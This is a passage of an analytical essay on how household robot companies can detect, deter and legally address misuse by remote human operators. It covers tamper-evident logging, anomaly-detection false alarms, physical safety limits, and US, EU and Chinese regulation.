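Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* adds a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine authenticates each entry with the current key, irreversibly computes the next key from it, and destroys the old one. Someone who takes over a robot at 10:30 therefore cannot forge its entry for 10:20. Anyone who has the first key can compute all the later ones, so the owner or an outside auditor should hold it rather than the company.

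No cryptographic logging method protects entries written after an insider takes control of the robot's software. An employee who can change that software could make it leave a drawer out of the log or report the wrong camera direction, and the false entries would still form a valid cryptographic chain. Cryptography can also make deletion of the log detectable, but it cannot prevent it.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest from the start. It might show one version to a customer and another to an auditor, so the people who hold fingerprints of the log need to compare them. Their tree-shaped log reduces the data needed for checks. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million could require 800 megabytes of data with an ordinary chain, while their prototype needed three kilobytes.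 An owner's phone could easily check that much after each session. Tampering will go undetected if nobody checks the log.

### How misuse has come to light

The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has long audited staff with sensitive access. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. Most had looked up or listened to a spouse, partner or former partner.

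Audit logs exposed four of the 12 cases. Five emerged through the employees' own admissions or lie-detector tests, and one because a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls. The NSA did not explain how it discovered the other two.

Log reviews could catch misuse within days. One member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and reviewers found the searches four days later. But an employee who had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 admitted it only in 2011, shortly before a lie-detector test. The man whose lover suspected him had been targeting women's phones for about five years.

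These cases support reviewing logs, but a robot company should expect its reviews to catch a smaller share of misuse. A former girlfriend's email address stands out in a list of intelligence targets, but an operator who glances at a letter through a robot's camera may leave nothing unusual in the log. A company that sells cleaning services is also unlikely to give its operators regular lie-detector tests, which led to more admissions at the NSA than any other method.

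Police use of licence-plate readers is a larger and less reassuring example. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with misuse or accused of it. One police chief looked up the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The system logged his searches, but the former girlfriend learned how many there were from a website that collects published police logs.

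According to the Institute for Justice, which reviewed dozens of romantic stalking cases, only a few were first discovered by internal investigations. Most came to light after victims complained. Reporters found several others from odd patterns in public logs, including the case of a Florida deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

Flock's logs made many of these cases provable, and David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, rightly told The Washington Post that the company had helped catch the known offenders. He also said they were "an infinitesimally small number" of officers, but many others may remain unknown because only about a quarter of agencies had switched on Flock's automatic review of searches. Ring, which had not monitored access to its videos, could not count its other offenders either, according to the FTC.

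### Warning signs in a robot session

Anomaly detection software flags unusual sessions or staff behaviour. Flock's version, which monitors police searches, looks for repeated queries about one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. A robot company has more data to analyse, including where the robot went and what it handled.

Leaving the task area is the easiest sign of misuse to detect, since the ticket specifies the room. Opening drawers is suspicious during vacuuming but normal when putting away cutlery, so the software has to compare each session with others for the same chore. To detect an operator lingering on a person, the robot could count the seconds in which someone stays near the centre of the camera view while the robot's hands are still. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as waiting for a toddler to move.

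A fourth sign is repeated interest in one home, such as an operator who keeps asking for the same household or a support agent who opens its recordings under several tickets. Hospital data suggest this is worth watching for. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied medical staff who had opened patients' records without permission. Of 326 repeat violations by staff who received no warning, 313 involved the same patient.

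None of these signs would reveal that an operator had read a bank statement while wiping the counter beside it. Covering the statement is a better safeguard against this than trying to detect it.

### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Suppose operators carry out 100,000 sessions and misuse ten of them. A detector flags 90% of the misused sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, since 1% of 99,990 is 999.9. The chance that any one alarm is real is

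(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0089,

or about 0.9%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms are what limit a detector's performance. In the robot example, a detector that caught every offender would add one real alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alarms and raise the share of real alarms to about 8%.

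The detector is still useful because it narrows 100,000 sessions to about 1,009 while missing no more than one of the ten that involve misuse. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, one person could check them all in about a month. At Tau's target of 1,000 cleanings a week, that would cover almost two years of sessions. The low percentage of alarms that are real misuse is mainly a reason not to punish anybody based on an alarm alone.

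Ten minutes may be optimistic. In September, Atlanta's police chief expected to finish investigating about 79 flagged searches within 60 days (Abusaid, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, 2026). On 18 November, the department still expected to need up to 60 more days (95.5 WSB, *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy*, 2026).

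Grouping alarms by operator helps a great deal against repeat offenders. Suppose 500 operators each carry out 200 of the 100,000 sessions. An honest operator would collect about two false alarms, while an operator responsible for all ten misused sessions would collect about 11 alarms in total. If false alarms fell at random, the chance that any of the other 499 operators would reach 11 is less than 1%, so a reviewer could start with the operator who had the most alarms. False alarms may not fall at random, though, because an operator who mostly cleans cluttered family homes might trigger more of them. Grouping also wouldn't help identify ten operators who each misused one session.

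### What tests of detectors have found

Tests of AI models on simulated office records suggest that a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to reach. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested an older Claude model on 385 computer logs, four of which showed insider misuse. The model caught all four but wrongly flagged 39 others, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. At that rate, the 100,000 robot sessions would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

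In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten AI models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. All ten eventually identified both offenders they were scored on. But when they examined records from before the misconduct began, most flagged about one of the 48 innocent employees, while one flagged 39. A company that looked only at how many offenders each model caught would have missed that difference.

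Eight of the ten models also accused a victim. In the simulation, one employee tricked another over the phone and then logged in to the victim's account, and these models treated the strange login as evidence against the account's owner. A robot company could make the same mistake if one operator borrowed another's login.

Today's models are more capable than these and probably raise fewer false alarms, but real staff may be harder to judge than simulated ones. Flynt cites an earlier comparison in which detectors averaged 0.99 out of 1 on the field's standard simulated data but 0.83 on a newer, more varied set. None of these tests used records from household robots, so a company should measure its own false-alarm rate before it relies on a detector.

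A company could also plant decoys. For example, it could add a recording of an empty show flat to its archive, label it "bedroom", and see who opens it without a ticket. Decoys suit stored footage better than live sessions, because operators should not be able to choose which home they see.

Even decoys can implicate honest people. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoys, found that demanding more evidence before accusing someone does not guarantee fewer false accusations. To catch the same share of offenders under a stricter rule, a company has to plant more decoys, and honest staff come across those too. In one modeled scenario with ten decoys, the chance of flagging an honest employee was more than 99.99%, even under the strictest rule. Companies should therefore put decoys where no ordinary task would lead staff to them.

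### Random checks, owner reports and quick warnings

Reviewers who check random sessions will occasionally find misuse that the detector missed. If they examine 5% of sessions, an operator who misuses a single session has a 5% chance of having it reviewed. If an operator misuses one session every week for a year, the chance that reviewers will examine at least one of the 52 is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Those odds may deter operators who know about them.

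Owners may spot misuse that a reviewer would miss, because they know what they asked for, such as whether the socks were meant to go in the bedside cabinet. After each session, the app could show them the operator's staff number, the robot's route on a floor plan, the drawers it opened and any pictures anyone saved. Victims of plate-reader misuse discovered it from much cruder records. Many owners will stop reading the reports after a few weeks, so the app should draw attention only to unusual events, such as the robot entering a room that was not on the ticket.

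The best evidence on what to do after an alarm comes from the hospital study by Jiang and colleagues. In 2018, a large medical centre's monitoring system flagged 444 staff for unauthorised access. The researchers chose 219 of them to receive an email that night saying that the hospital had noticed and that unauthorised access violated privacy. Over the seven-month study, four of the 219 (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no warning.

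That is a very large effect for an email, but the study covered a single centre, and one author worked for a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The system also counted only the violations it detected, so some warned staff may have found other ways to look. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it suggests that many people snoop because they think nobody is watching.

A robot company would have to word its emails more carefully, because almost all the alarms in the robot example are false, whereas the hospital later confirmed that every access in the study was a real violation. The company could send the operator a neutral message saying that the system has selected the session for review and asking for an explanation. This would show a dishonest operator that somebody was checking, and let an honest one reply that the customer had asked for the drawer to be tidied.

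Flock takes a harsher approach. In August 2026 it made its automatic review compulsory, and the system now locks out users with suspicious searches until an administrator has checked them, according to Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026). A robot company could reasonably lock out an operator who tries to export footage. If it locked out operators for every alarm, it would suspend about 1,000 honest sessions to stop nine dishonest ones, and it would interrupt some robots while they were holding dishes.

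### Keeping the recording from becoming the leak

A full video of a remote session would settle many disputes, but it also gives the staff who review it more intimate footage of the customer's home, which they could misuse themselves. The Washington Post reported that prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct for allegedly using Flock to follow someone, after he had investigated a fellow officer for misusing the same system.

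For most sessions, the company could keep only the log, called metadata because it describes the session without containing the pictures. A reviewer can see from it that the robot entered a bedroom, but not who was there. The log is still sensitive, since months of entries could show when a family is out. Schneier and Kelsey designed their log so that a reviewer can receive keys to only some kinds of entry. A reviewer investigating an export, for instance, would not need the robot's route.

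Metadata cannot show whether an operator was watching a woman undress or looking for the laundry basket behind her. If the company also keeps video, the robot should encrypt it before it leaves the home. If only the owner holds the key, staff cannot open the recording, but a controlling partner can. Splitting the key between the owner and an outside auditor guards against both, because the two have to agree before anyone can watch. The robot generates a random number as one half and subtracts it from the key to get the other, so neither half alone reveals anything about the key.

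Split keys make random checks of video harder, because each check would need the owner's consent. Reviewers could instead check the metadata of randomly chosen sessions and ask for the video only if something looked wrong.

Deleting video early limits how much can leak but can also destroy evidence. Flock has cut its standard storage period from 30 days to a week for new customers. A week would be enough for an owner who reads the session report the same evening, but not for one who hears a rumour months later. A company could delete video after 30 days unless somebody has complained, and keep the metadata for several years. Crosby and Wallach show how to delete old log entries under an agreed rule while proving that nobody removed any others.

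Tau already records every visit for training, so it could review sessions for misuse without collecting anything more. Asking Tau to delete the video soon after a visit protects customers from leaks but may also erase the evidence of what the operator did. A customer who suspects misuse should therefore complain first and request deletion after the investigation.

### Operators under surveillance

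Monitoring also affects the operators, nearly all of whom will have done nothing wrong. A 2026 New Jersey lawsuit shows how badly an employer can handle this. Cybernews' *She lost her job for refusing to be monitored by AI* reports that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions told a woman who had worked remotely since 2018 that software would photograph her through her webcam every three minutes, or about 160 times a day. She has lupus, an autoimmune disease that stress can aggravate, and her doctor asked the company to take the photographs less often. The company told her to accept the monitoring, commute six hours a day to the office, or lose her job. It dismissed her in September, and her lawyers say it failed to reasonably accommodate her illness.

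A robot company has less need for such photographs. An operator can do harm only through the robot, and the company can record the robot's movements without filming the operator's face. The company does need to know who is wearing the headset, but checking at sign-in and after each break would be far less intrusive than checking every three minutes. It should not use the headset's tracking data to rank operators by speed or guess at their mood, or staff will come to see the system as a way to make them work harder rather than a way to protect customers.

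False alarms also burden operators. In the earlier example, each of the 500 operators would face about two over 200 sessions. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a short question, but not if it leads to a suspension. Operators should be able to read their own logs, explain what happened, and appeal to someone other than their supervisor. New Jersey is considering a law that would require an independent auditor to approve AI monitoring of workers. An outside auditor who already held the log's fingerprints would be well placed to hear appeals.

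Operators also benefit from a reliable log. If a customer accuses an operator of finding a necklace in a drawer and telling an accomplice where it was, the log can show that the robot never opened that drawer.

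## What an operator could do with the robot's body

Operators control the robot's arms and legs as well as its cameras, and some researchers worry that this adds dangers that video filters and warning lights do little to reduce. Blurring a toddler in the video protects her privacy but does not prevent an operator from steering a 30 kg robot into her. Logging does not prevent physical misuse either, though it can show afterwards that a robot opened a drawer.

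Others think such fears are premature for machines this clumsy, which is fair for violence, since present robots would be poor at attacking a healthy adult. Road to VR's reviewer watched NEO's press trial and worried more about spilled detergent or a broken vase than about anything out of science fiction. But an operator needs very little strength or speed to search a desk, hide a passport or open the front door.

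### What researchers foresaw in 2009

Security researchers at the University of Washington listed many of these harms in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009), when household robots were little more than toys. They tested three models. The Rovio and the Spykee were cameras on wheels, and the RoboSapien V2 had hands but could not send video.

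Someone who hijacked a household robot might use it to break fragile objects, hide things or throw them away, trip an elderly person, or play sounds to confuse someone with dementia. They could make it chase the family dog all day while the owner was out. A more capable robot might unlock a door or open a window for a burglar.

The RoboSapien could pick up a set of keys, but its grip was too weak to open a door by its knob. In one experiment it held the keys up while the Rovio filmed them, because neither toy could do both. The researchers got a clear picture, from which somebody could in principle have copied the keys, though they did not make a copy themselves.

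NEO and Tau's robots each have both cameras and hands, so one robot is now enough. Denning and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had to break in, but an operator already has control of the robot when the session starts.

### How strong and fast the robots are

1X says NEO can run at up to 6.2 metres a second, more than four times its walking speed, and move its hands at 8 metres a second. The robot can lift 154 pounds (70 kg) and carry 55 pounds (25 kg). Its arm payload is 18 pounds (8 kg), enough for a laptop or a jewellery box. These are the manufacturer's maximum figures, and NEO was far slower when a person controlled it in the press trial.

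NEO has a soft body, with a springy polymer lattice around the hardware and covers over the joints that keep fingers from getting caught. 1X reports a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a car-crash testing measure that combines how hard and how long a blow accelerates the head. For a constant acceleration of *a* times gravity lasting *t* seconds, the score is *t* × *a*²·⁵, so 50 times gravity for a hundredth of a second gives about 177. US crash-test rules allow up to 700 for a dummy representing an average man and 390 for one representing a one-year-old.

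A score below 250 is therefore good, but 1X's product page does not specify whether the score applies to a swinging hand, a collision or a fall. The score also covers only head injuries, and an older person whom a robot knocks over may be more likely to break a hip than to injure their head. Padding on the robot also does not soften a hard object in its hand.

The robot may be more dangerous if it falls on someone than if it walks into them. At walking speed, a 30 kg robot has about 29 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, toppling over releases about 235 joules, eight times as much, though only part of that would reach a person underneath.

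Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who warned about falls and pinching grippers, told CBS News that "you wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby", referring to humanoids in general. NEO's covered joints reduce the risk of pinching, but its fingers still have to close on objects. Tau's robot is shorter than NEO, at 1.32 metres, but slightly heavier, at about 35 kg, according to Newsit.

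Robot hands are improving quickly. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, which help it hold a glass without crushing it. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) describes the hands screwing in a light bulb and pulling a zip, so an operator could also use them to open a handbag.

### Searching, hiding and unlocking

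An operator could sift through a pile of letters or look through a drawer while putting socks away. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, prying drivers pushed objects around to read their labels. Even if a filter hides the print, the operator may still learn what the household owns and where it keeps those things.

An operator could use the robot to hide things without an accomplice, but would still need one to come and collect a stolen ring. Hiding a hearing aid or a box of pills could harm someone who lives alone, and a person with a failing memory might blame themselves for losing it.

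If a robot can open the front door, an operator could use it to let in a burglar. Many front doors open from the inside without a key. Doors that need one are harder for a robot to open. The roboticist Benjie Holson made using a key one of the most difficult challenges in a set he proposed for humanoids in September 2025, and he expected robots to need years. Scientific American reported that one company's robot was completing challenges from the set within months.

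A family might put its own camera in the living room to watch the robot, but an operator could use the robot to turn that camera to the wall or unplug it. If the camera stores its video elsewhere, the family will still have a recording of the robot approaching. The camera should also alert them when it goes offline.

### Frightening people and breaking things

An operator can frighten someone without touching them by making the robot follow them from room to room or stand in a doorway. The robot's speaker makes this easier, especially on Tau's robots, whose operators cannot hear a resident beg them to stop.

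Unwanted touching takes no strength either. SMARTmania reported that 1X's demonstration videos show NEO walking up to a person and taking a mug from them, so approaching people is already part of its normal use. A pet is in more danger than an adult because it is small, lives at floor level and cannot tell anyone what happened. An operator could easily shut a cat in a cupboard, for example.

Deliberate damage would be hard to tell from an accident. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the robot still knocked things over and left taps dripping on the *MIT Technology Review* reporter's second visit from Tau, although that visit went better than the first. Nobody suggested that the operator did this on purpose. A malicious operator could do the same and blame the robot, and the log would record the robot's movements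 but not whether the operator intended the damage. Repeated breakages in different homes under the same operator might show that they were deliberate.

### The nearest real cases

News searches on 6 December 2026, covering NEO since June and Tau since July, found no report of an operator physically misusing either robot. This is only slightly reassuring, because even if operators misused Tau's robots on 1.5% of visits, there would be about a 5% chance of no misuse in the first 200 visits. Some victims would also not notice the misuse, or not tell a journalist.

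Official figures are scarce too. In August 2026 KQED reported that Mueller, a county official in California, wanted a permit system for humanoid robots, partly to collect data on fires and other safety problems. He said such data is very valuable to public agencies.

The clearest evidence of how an operator could misuse a robot's speaker comes from Ring cameras, though the people responsible were outside hackers with customers' passwords, not staff. According to the FTC, they got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. They used the two-way audio on some cameras to taunt children with racist slurs, sexually proposition people, and threaten to hurt a family if it did not pay a ransom.

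Those hackers could speak to people but not touch them. The same threat would be far more frightening from a robot with hands standing in the room. But if the company logs who is connected, an operator who made the threat would be easier to identify than an anonymous hacker, and that risk probably deters most employees.

Airbnb host Sean Donovan sued The Bot Company, a home-robot start-up, in San Francisco on 26 May 2026 over damage in his house, where the company had been testing a robot (SFist, *Startup Run By Ex-Cruise CEO Accused of Damaging Airbnb While Testing Robot*, 2026). Donovan alleges that the company booked the house without telling him about the test, and he is claiming $12,383.50.

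According to The Next Web's *Kyle Vogt's Bot Company is being sued* (2026), Donovan said he followed a bundle of wires into the house and found a six-foot machine on treads. He counted more than 30 people coming and going. Afterwards, a family dining table had scratches and water marks, a pottery set was missing, and cutlery was in different drawers and rooms. The complaint also alleges that someone entered a locked closet.

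These are allegations, and a news search on 6 December found no ruling. Tom's Hardware's *A robot startup is wreaking havoc on short-term rentals in San Francisco* described similar complaints from other hosts and reported that the company had not responded.

The case differs from operator misuse because the workers were in the house, and nobody alleges that any of them deliberately used the robot to do harm. It is also unclear what the robot did. According to El Español's *Un Airbnb, un robot secreto y una demanda*, Donovan suspects that its mechanical arms broke the crockery by accident. Without a record of the robot's movements, he cannot easily tell its damage from damage done by 30 people. A customer would have the same difficulty if their children used the same kitchen as the robot.

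### Limits on force and speed

A force limit caps how hard each of the robot's motors can push. If the robot's hand meets an obstacle, such as somebody's arm, the force rises only as far as the cap and stays there, however far the operator moves the controller. The cap has to be in the robot's own motor software, where an operator cannot change it.

Setting the force cap is difficult because the robot needs force to do useful work. Holding an 8 kg load takes about 80 newtons. A cap of 20 newtons would make the arm much safer, but the robot could lift only about 2 kg, less than a full casserole dish. The software could allow more force for lifting than for pushing sideways, and lower both limits when somebody is within reach.

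Speed is easier to limit. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a hand moving at half a metre a second has 1/256 of the energy it has at NEO's top hand speed of 8 metres a second. Operators already work slowly, so a limit would have little effect on their work. 1X could also disable running during Expert sessions, since household chores don't require it.

Even strict limits would leave most kinds of misuse untouched.

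| Misuse | What it takes | Would a force or speed limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers, reading papers | A light pull | No |
| Taking or hiding small objects | Lifting a few hundred grams | No |
| Unlocking a door from inside | Turning a latch or handle | Rarely |
| Disabling another camera | Turning or unplugging it | No |
| Threats through the speaker | No movement | No |
| Frightening or touching someone | Getting close | Partly, by preventing sudden movements |
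| Hurting a person or pet | Weight, speed or grip | Yes, but not in a fall |
| Breaking things | Often just a nudge | Only for sturdy things |

Any force limit that lets a robot do housework also lets it open a drawer that a child could open. Force limits are therefore nearly useless against theft and snooping, though they are essential for safety.

### Stopping the robot in time

A robot could stop automatically when someone comes too close. If it reacts in a tenth of a second and slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 0.6 metres to stop from walking speed. From NEO's top running speed, it would need about 10 metres, which is longer than most rooms.

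Automatic halting also interferes with chores. A robot that stops whenever somebody is within a metre cannot take a mug from them, and a curious dog could stop it from cleaning. A better rule would let the robot approach slowly and touch a person only after they reach towards it. On Tau's robots, this protection seems to depend on the operator. Koch told CBS News that the technicians watch to keep people and robots apart, but this does not protect anyone from a technician who misuses the controls.

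A stop button on the robot that cuts power to the motors works whatever the operator, the network or the software is doing. Cutting power is usually safe on a wheeled robot, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If it loses power while leaning over a bed, it may fall on the person lying there.

The button should therefore immediately disconnect the operator and let the robot's own software lower it to the floor, then cut the power once the robot is down or after a few seconds. Tau's robot already has a mode in which it lies down, so the movement is possible. There should also be a button on a cord or a wristband, because a frightened person will not want to walk up to the robot to switch it off.

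A stop button works only if someone is there to press it. Tau requires an adult to stay home, which serves as a form of consent and also provides a witness who can step in if the robot corners a pet. An adult on the phone in the kitchen would probably hear a vase break but not a bedside drawer opening. NEO's owner may be out, so NEO depends more on limits that work without a witness.

### Objects the robot should refuse

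Børnich says NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, Road to VR reported. Cooking is completely blocked at first, according to SMARTmania. These limits address the worst ways to hurt someone with a robot if they apply during Expert sessions and the Expert cannot override them. Neither account makes clear whether both conditions hold.

To enforce such a rule, software on the robot has to recognise an object before the hand closes on it. It should recognise a knife on a worktop, but might miss one under a tea towel. The rule also means that somebody else has to load the sharp knives into the dishwasher.

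Tau bans work involving medication or cash, according to PYMNTS. The ban limits which jobs a customer can book, but it does not physically prevent an operator from picking up banknotes left on a table the robot is wiping. Customers should put money and pills away before the visit, as they might for a new cleaner.

A list of forbidden objects could also prevent some thefts, if it covered wallets, passports and jewellery boxes. It couldn't cover everything a thief might take, because the robot has to handle most of the objects in a home to tidy it.

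### Why task limits are hard to write

A company could go further and allow only the movements that the booked task needs. During a laundry session, the robot would pick up clothes, fold them and put them on a shelf, and would ignore any other command. The operator could not then unlock the front door or search the desk.

Restricting operators to the movements a task requires is difficult because customers need operators for the jobs the software can't handle. To check whether each movement is part of folding a fitted sheet, the software would need a detailed model of how to fold one, and with that model the robot might not need an operator. A strict list of permitted movements would also block useful improvisation, such as moving a chair to reach a sock.

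It is easier to list what a task never needs. Folding clothes, for example, never requires touching the front-door lock, and software can detect the robot's hand approaching the lock without having to recognise the task. The software could block the robot from touching locks, other cameras and power sockets in every remote session unless the owner has approved it for that booking. Combined with the no-go zones described earlier, this would prevent some of the most serious misuse and interfere little with ordinary work.

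Drawers are harder to restrict because the robot has to open one to put away socks. The owner could mark the sock drawer during setup and make the others off limits to the operator. The operator then couldn't search the desk, but could still find anything kept under the socks.

Companies can also give operators less direct control. An operator who can only point to places or objects has far fewer ways to misuse a robot than one who drives its hands. The operator could mark an area on a floor plan for the robot to vacuum, leaving it to move its own arms and legs. For a harder chore, the operator might point to the corner of a sheet and let the robot grasp it.

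This will become practical for more chores as the software improves, but companies have a reason to delay it. A person's hand movements are much better training data for teaching a robot to scrub a bath than a tap on a floor plan is.

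## What the law punishes and requires

A company that gains from giving operators full control may restrict them only if misuse would harm the company. Those who trust companies to police their own staff assume that prosecutions and fines provide that incentive. Critics object that the law acts years late, and only on misuse that someone has discovered. Criminal law punishes the operator, consumer law holds the company to its promises, and data-protection and product rules impose duties before any misuse occurs.

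### When a valid login is a defence

The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. An outside hacker clearly violates it, but an operator logs in with the company's permission, so a prosecutor has to show that the operator exceeded that access.

The US Supreme Court made it harder to prosecute insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use. The Court ruled 6–3 that this did not violate the Act. People exceed their authorized access only when they enter files, folders or databases that are closed to them, so opening something they are allowed to open is not a violation, even if their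 motive is bad. The majority compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. It did not decide whether only technology can close the gate, or whether a contract or workplace policy can too.

The ruling makes a company's technical limits matter in court as well.

| What the operator does | Computer crime under *Van Buren*? | Other offences that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a bank statement during an approved session | Probably not | Fraud, if the operator uses the details |
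| Watches someone undress during an approved session | Probably not | Voyeurism, if a prosecutor can prove intent |
| Connects at night when only the handbook forbids it | Unclear | Voyeurism or stalking |
| Gets around software that blocks the connection | Probably | Voyeurism or stalking |
| Unlocks the door for a burglar | Probably not | Burglary, as an accomplice |

A company that lets every operator access every robot therefore makes misuse easier to commit and harder to prosecute. Telesforo Aviles, the ADT technician, pleaded guilty before the ruling, but it probably would not have given him a defense, because he had added himself to accounts that nobody had given him access to.

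Voyeurism laws apply regardless of how the watcher logged in. California's makes it a misdemeanour to use a camera or other device to view the inside of a bedroom, bathroom or similar private place with intent to invade the privacy of someone there. Intent is hard to prove, because an operator asked to make a customer's bed can say that the customer walked in during the task. A log of where the camera pointed, and for how long, would help a jury decide whether the operator intended to watch.

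Stalking laws fit secret watching less well. California's requires a credible threat, which a hidden watcher doesn't make. The federal cyberstalking law covers surveillance, but only when it is done with intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, and an operator who hopes to go unnoticed may not have that intent.

Wiretapping laws mainly protect conversations, so silent video usually falls outside them. California forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. NEO's owner can approve a session but cannot consent for a guest talking in the next room. Tau largely avoids the problem by keeping its microphones off.

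### The terms of the Ring order

The FTC brought its case against Ring under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The case led to the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), the most detailed American model for controlling staff who can see into homes. The order binds only Ring, but the FTC could seek similar terms from a robot company.

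| Subject | What Ring must do | How well it would suit a robot company |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay $5.8 million | Well |
| Deletion | Destroy recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and labelled, and the models built from them | Well, and it could cost the company its main product |
| Human review | Forbid staff to watch recordings except for listed reasons | Well for stored footage, badly for live sessions |
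| Staff access | Require multi-factor login, approved network addresses and a yearly review of who needs access | Well |
| Logging | Log and monitor every time staff open a recording | Well, if it also covers commands to the robot |
| Outside checks | Pay for an independent assessment after one year, then every two years for 20 years | Well |
| Incident reports | Tell the FTC when someone improperly opens recordings from ten or more accounts, or when another law requires a report to government | Badly for a stalker who watches one home |

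Multi-factor login requires staff to give a second proof of identity besides a password. It would stop an operator from logging in with only a colleague's password, but not from misusing their own login.

The permitted reasons for human review include complying with a legal demand, investigating illegal activity, preventing harm and having the user's express consent. Reviewers must be trained and must attest that they will watch only for the stated purpose. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the company must explain the viewing separately from its privacy policy. The Roomba testers' agreement did not mention human viewers, so it probably would not have met the consent requirement.

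The order covers live video as well as recordings, but its definition of a protected recording excludes anything a user has submitted, with express consent, for customer service or research. A robot owner who approves a teleoperation session arguably submits video in this way, so the limits on review and the duty to log could stop applying when the operator connects. An order for a robot company would need to treat approval as permission for one task and keep every other safeguard in force.

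The independent assessments are probably the order's most valuable term. An FTC official can reject the assessor. The assessor must examine evidence and may not rely mainly on what Ring's managers say. Ring's chief executive must also certify compliance every year. 1X's customers have no comparable outside check on Børnich's assurance that the company monitors its operators.

### What a written promise is worth

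A deception case rests on a difference between what a company told customers and what it did. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC alleged that Ring had misleadingly presented its cameras as a secure way to watch private areas of the home. Such a case is easier to make when the company's promises were specific. For example, if a Tau supervisor opened the live feed while in a hotel room, the FTC could point to Tau's statement that the feed reaches only a station in its own building.

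1X's promises about owner approval, permitted hours and blurring are also specific enough for a regulator to test. Press accounts such as Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) are useful evidence of what the company told the public, but a dated policy from 1X would be better.

The website policy that 1X published in October 2025 does not fill that gap, because it does not cover the robot's video. It is unclear whether the company has since issued a policy for NEO owners. Such policies are normal for robots. For example, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* covers data from its four-legged robot and how that data reaches the company.

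The pre-order terms weaken a customer's position further. 1X says that those terms and the website policy are the entire agreement and replace any earlier written or oral one. It also caps its liability under the terms at the $200 deposit. A customer who ordered because of something Børnich said in an interview would struggle to enforce that statement as a contract. The terms of sale, which buyers see later, may be more generous. Neither document stops the FTC from treating an advertisement as deceptive.

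A company that says nothing can still violate Section 5, which also bans unfair practices that cause substantial harm customers cannot reasonably avoid. The FTC accused Ring of both deception and unfairness. It also objected that Ring had buried in its terms of service the right it claimed to use customers' videos. Tau's frank disclosures protect it from many charges of deception, but if it let staff browse bedroom footage without controls, the FTC could still call that unfair.

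### Europe's rules for data and products

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers robot operators, although it does not mention them. Its definition of processing includes consulting personal data, so an operator who watches video without recording it is still processing personal data. The company that decides why and how to use the video is the controller. An outside firm that handles the video for the controller is a processor, and needs a contract that limits it to the controller's instructions. Both must keep the data secure, including from their own staff.

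A company can't easily escape liability by blaming a rogue employee. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU's highest court ruled that a data controller cannot avoid paying compensation simply because someone under its authority ignored instructions. An employee who spies for personal reasons may also become personally liable, but the company would still have to show that its security was adequate. Fines for poor security can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

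The EU's newer Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products and probably also the remote software that a robot needs to do its job. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours. The main design duties start on 11 December 2027. They include controlling and recording who accesses the product's data and functions.

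Those duties would favour a robot that checks the owner's approval itself. But the Act is mainly about products that outsiders can break into, so the GDPR is the stronger law for misuse by staff. An operator who misuses an approved session doesn't exploit a software flaw, and the Act sets no rules for vetting operators or for what they may look at.

### China's plan for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. The ministry's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments until 9 December. The public is commenting on whether to start drafting the standards, and each has 18 months to be drafted, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). The standards are unlikely to be binding before the middle of 2028.

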